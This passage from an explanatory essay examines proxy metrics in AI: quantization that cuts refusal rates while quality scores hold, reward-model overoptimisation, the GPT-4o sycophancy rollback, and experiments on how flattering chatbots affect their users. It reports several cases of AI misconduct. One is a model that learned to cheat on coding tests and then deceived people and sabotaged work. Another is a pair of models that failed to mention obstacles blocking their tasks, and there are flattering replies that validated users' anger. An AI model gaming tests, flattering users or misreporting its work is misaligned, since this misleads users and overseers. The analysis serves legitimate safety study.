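Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and ordinary quality scores don't measure whether a compressed copy still does. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and storage format across six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used the 4-bit methods AWQ or GPTQ. The other two used llama.cpp's 3-bit and 2-bit formats, and their refusal rates fell by 14 and 12 points. On a second measure, scored by an AI judge, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in every llama.cpp version with 4 bits or more.

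Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization did not shift safety behaviour in a consistent direction. Of three small models, one became more likely to continue a harmful reply, Llama 3.2 3B became more likely to refuse, and the third did not change significantly. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B, however, refused over 20 percentage points less often. The two studies used different requests and methods.

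Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with scrambled ones of the same size, which had almost no effect on average. The outcome therefore depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their size. This looks more like a disturbance that can shift behaviour in either direction than the exhaustion of a shared resource. The effect was also avoidable, since llama.cpp's 4-bit format did not significantly change the behaviour of either affected model.

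### Remedies

Reporting results by group is the most direct remedy, and it would reveal the loss in the 10,000-item example. It can also reveal changes that cancel out overall. In one 3-bit model tested by Wu and colleagues, preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 for women, while the overall figure hardly moved. However, small groups give noisy results. In another compressed model, stereotyping of secretaries fell by 53 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 to 78. Someone also has to choose the right groups in advance and label the test items.

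Choosing calibration data to cover rare cases has limited benefit. When Marie and Fujita calibrated a 2-bit model on Bengali instead of English, its score for translating into Bengali rose from 44.9 to 48.0. The original model had scored 75.6, so this recovered only a tenth of the loss. At 4 bits the choice made no difference. Borgersen and Goodwin found that calibrating on English, Norwegian or Malayalam made no significant difference even at 2 bits, but they used a 70-billion-weight model and tested it only in English and Norwegian. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports a more favourable result for an 8-billion-weight model, where calibrating on a mixture of languages gave the best average text prediction across ten languages.

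Better text prediction may not restore the abilities people care about. Thomas added a small correction for each language to 3-bit models. It recovered 70% to 83% of the lost text-prediction performance in languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test.

Engineers can also measure how often a compressed model agrees with the original, which requires no labels or groups. Reports often give KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next word. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested 802 altered copies of 19 models and found a better measure, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If total variation averages 0.10, the models' top choice of next word will differ about 10% of the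 time. In comparisons across different models and texts, ranking by KL divergence put the wrong copy closer to its original in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

Agreement is a limited counter-metric, partly because some disagreement is harmless. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, going from 16 to 8 bits changed 5% of answers but left accuracy the same. An average rate of agreement can also hide problems in a rare group, just as average accuracy can. Hooker and colleagues suggest having people inspect the items on which the compressed and original networks disagree. In their photographs, under-represented groups appeared more often among those items than in the data as a whole, so reviewers could find the groups at risk without labelling everything first.

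## Language models trained to raise a score

Compressing a language model changes some of its answers by accident. Developers also change its answers on purpose, by training it to raise a score that stands in for what people want from it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way of doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one.
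2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model saves people from rating every answer. But training changes the language model's answers, so the reward model is soon scoring answers unlike those it learned from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, therefore recommends checking the finished language model with new human ratings and safety tests in addition to the reward model's score.

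A high score can mislead because the reward model predicts people's ratings badly, or because people give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. Researchers have studied bad predictions mostly with simulated raters, and misleading ratings with experiments on users.

### The gold-reward experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of bad predictions. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

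The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's, which for best-of-n is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where zero is the original model's average. α is the rate at which the gold score rises at first, and β is the rate at which further optimisation erodes the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β.

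Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 148 answers. Picking the best of 1,000 gives a gold score about 5% below the peak, and picking the best of about 24 million gives a score no better than the original model's.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). In both cases β was smaller for larger reward models, so the decline was slower.

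Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. A reward model trained on examples in which longer answers are usually better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Developers often try to prevent this by penalising the language model for moving away from its original version. In this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

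Past the peak, the same optimisation raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score, which is good evidence that the optimisation causes the decline. But the gold score is a single number, so it doesn't show which quality of the answers got worse, and it isn't a human judgement. The language models were also versions of GPT-3, which are now long out of date.

### What newer studies have confirmed and revised

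The rise and fall also appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results of these methods well with GPT-4 as the judge, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Optimising a proxy does not always lower the true score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every answer's true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so choosing the top-ranked answer does no harm. The paper also cites theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey,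 describes the same work as showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods. The constant-error example shows that this pattern can't apply to every imperfect proxy.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of collecting more ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

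√min(ln M, K).

Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. More ratings raise this limit very slowly. In the simplest version of the rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, Aouad and colleagues found that their prediction fitted the effect of M with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. A curve based on ln M instead of its square root fitted nearly as well in several settings, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They have not yet tested the rule with human ratings, or by training a language model rather than selecting among its answers.

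A more accurate reward model can be worse to train against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared AI judges that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained against the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

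In one comparison, the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 during training against a reasoning judge, whereas it peaked at 961 with an immediate judge. The two judges learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. A follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Even so, developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test are relying on another proxy.

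Another remedy is to collect new ratings during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey reports later experiments by Wolf and colleagues that fit this pattern. Retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

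### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

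Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some of them were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on AI, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

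The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is a good case of displacement because the update drew favourable feedback from users but made the model more sycophantic than the previous version. The evidence is weaker on which part of the update increased sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's initial explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later said only that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and it did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up signal.

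The main reward signal discouraged sycophancy during training, but the new signals reduced that signal's influence. The release tests did not measure sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement showing that the balance between the signals had changed.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning trials with volunteers before some launches. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. The sycophancy tests are a useful counter-metric, but the promise to block launches matters more because it also covers problems nobody has written a test for.

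### What flattery does to users

OpenAI's account does not measure whether the flattery harmed anyone. Researchers have since tested this by randomly assigning people to use a flattering AI or a less flattering one.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third. In two of the three, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read an AI's reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. The table shows how participants whose AI flattered them differed from those whose AI disapproved of what they had done.

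| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the AI's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. A company that trained a model on such ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

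The live chat is more realistic but harder to interpret. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. There was also no neutral AI for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. In its longest experiment, 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal matters with one every other day for three weeks. Those who used the flattering AI spent no less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Although the effect is small, it reflects how people felt about their own lives after weeks of use,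 not just after one conversation.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. But in a separate test, one conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral AI did. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving AI, though the questions differed between the two studies.

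Flattery by a model doesn't always do measurable harm to its users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 200 people discuss policy with it and another 198 use it for feedback on emails. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 81.9% with instructions to be objective, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with instructions to flatter strongly. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying. But the version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the results can't rule out modest effects.

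The strongly flattering version received no higher ratings than the ordinary one. Making this model flatter people more would therefore have made it much less accurate without detectably raising approval. The ordinary version may already have been flattering enough to get most of the benefit.

Because these studies assigned people at random, they show that flattery caused the differences in ratings and judgement. However, the researchers instructed the models to flatter, so the flattery did not come from optimisation. OpenAI's update did involve optimisation, but nobody measured the harm. A complete test would train one copy of a model on users' ratings and another without them, then compare the judgement of the people who used each.

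### Cheating that spread beyond the tests

A model can also raise its score by cheating. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned during training to cheat on coding tests by making them pass without solving the problem. The model had previously been trained on documents describing such tricks. After learning to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated settings, for instance by deceiving people and sabotaging work. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved its behaviour in similar conversations but not in all other tasks.

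Anthropic found three ways to prevent the wider misbehaviour. Developers could stop the model from cheating, make its safety training more varied, or tell it during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. With the third method, the model still cheated on the tests, but the misbehaviour largely stopped spreading.

The gain in the score was false, as it was with Volkswagen's defeat devices, so this is not a standard case of displacement. Unlike those devices, the training that raised the score also made the model behave worse elsewhere. The resource models don't explain this result well, because a model that cheats with permission gets the same false score without the wider damage. This means that honest conduct and high scores did not draw on the same limited resource. It is more likely that the training taught the model something general about how to behave, and that the permission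 changed what it learned.

### Fewer improper actions, more omissions

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But it also reported that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

The figures don't show that the same change in training caused both the better conduct and the omissions, because they compare whole models that differ in many ways. A link is plausible, since a model that stops using improper workarounds will more often get stuck and have something to disclose. OpenAI could test for one by training two copies of a model that differ only in the training against improper actions. The omissions seem largely avoidable, because OpenAI substantially reduced them by adding instructions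 in its coding tool, Codex.

### A proposed limit on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and lower is better. Developers measure this loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later, so it doesn't affect the measurement.

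In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not pass a limit until they had got better at understanding and monitoring AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures from tests on the company's unpublished code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further major advances at around 0.68 to 0.70.

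A limit in that range could soon matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's figure has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家), Kaplan warned that companies could game the measure, and that limiting pretraining alone could lead them to use more reinforcement learning. If the rewards were flawed, this could produce models that optimise for scores or pursue the wrong goals.

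The report also gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's older models on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Perplexity therefore leaves out much of what makes a model powerful. Pachocki acknowledges in the post that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity.

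Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning is a prediction of displacement that nobody has observed yet, because the limit that would cause it doesn't exist. As with tall chimneys, a company that must keep one reading within a limit has a reason to look for gains that the reading doesn't cover. In this case, it could move researchers and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

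The prediction will be hard to test because companies moved in this direction even without a limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress over almost three years came from later stages of training. An increase in reinforcement learning after a limit took effect would therefore not show that the limit caused it. Better evidence would be a sudden shift at companies that had reached the limit but not at those still well short of it.

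Even then, someone would have to show that the additional reinforcement learning made models behave worse. Anthropic's figures are only suggestive. Its automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had a larger pretrained model. But Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes the trend harder to interpret.

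Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of finished models' capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring. A company could not avoid those tests by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning, because they take place after that stage.
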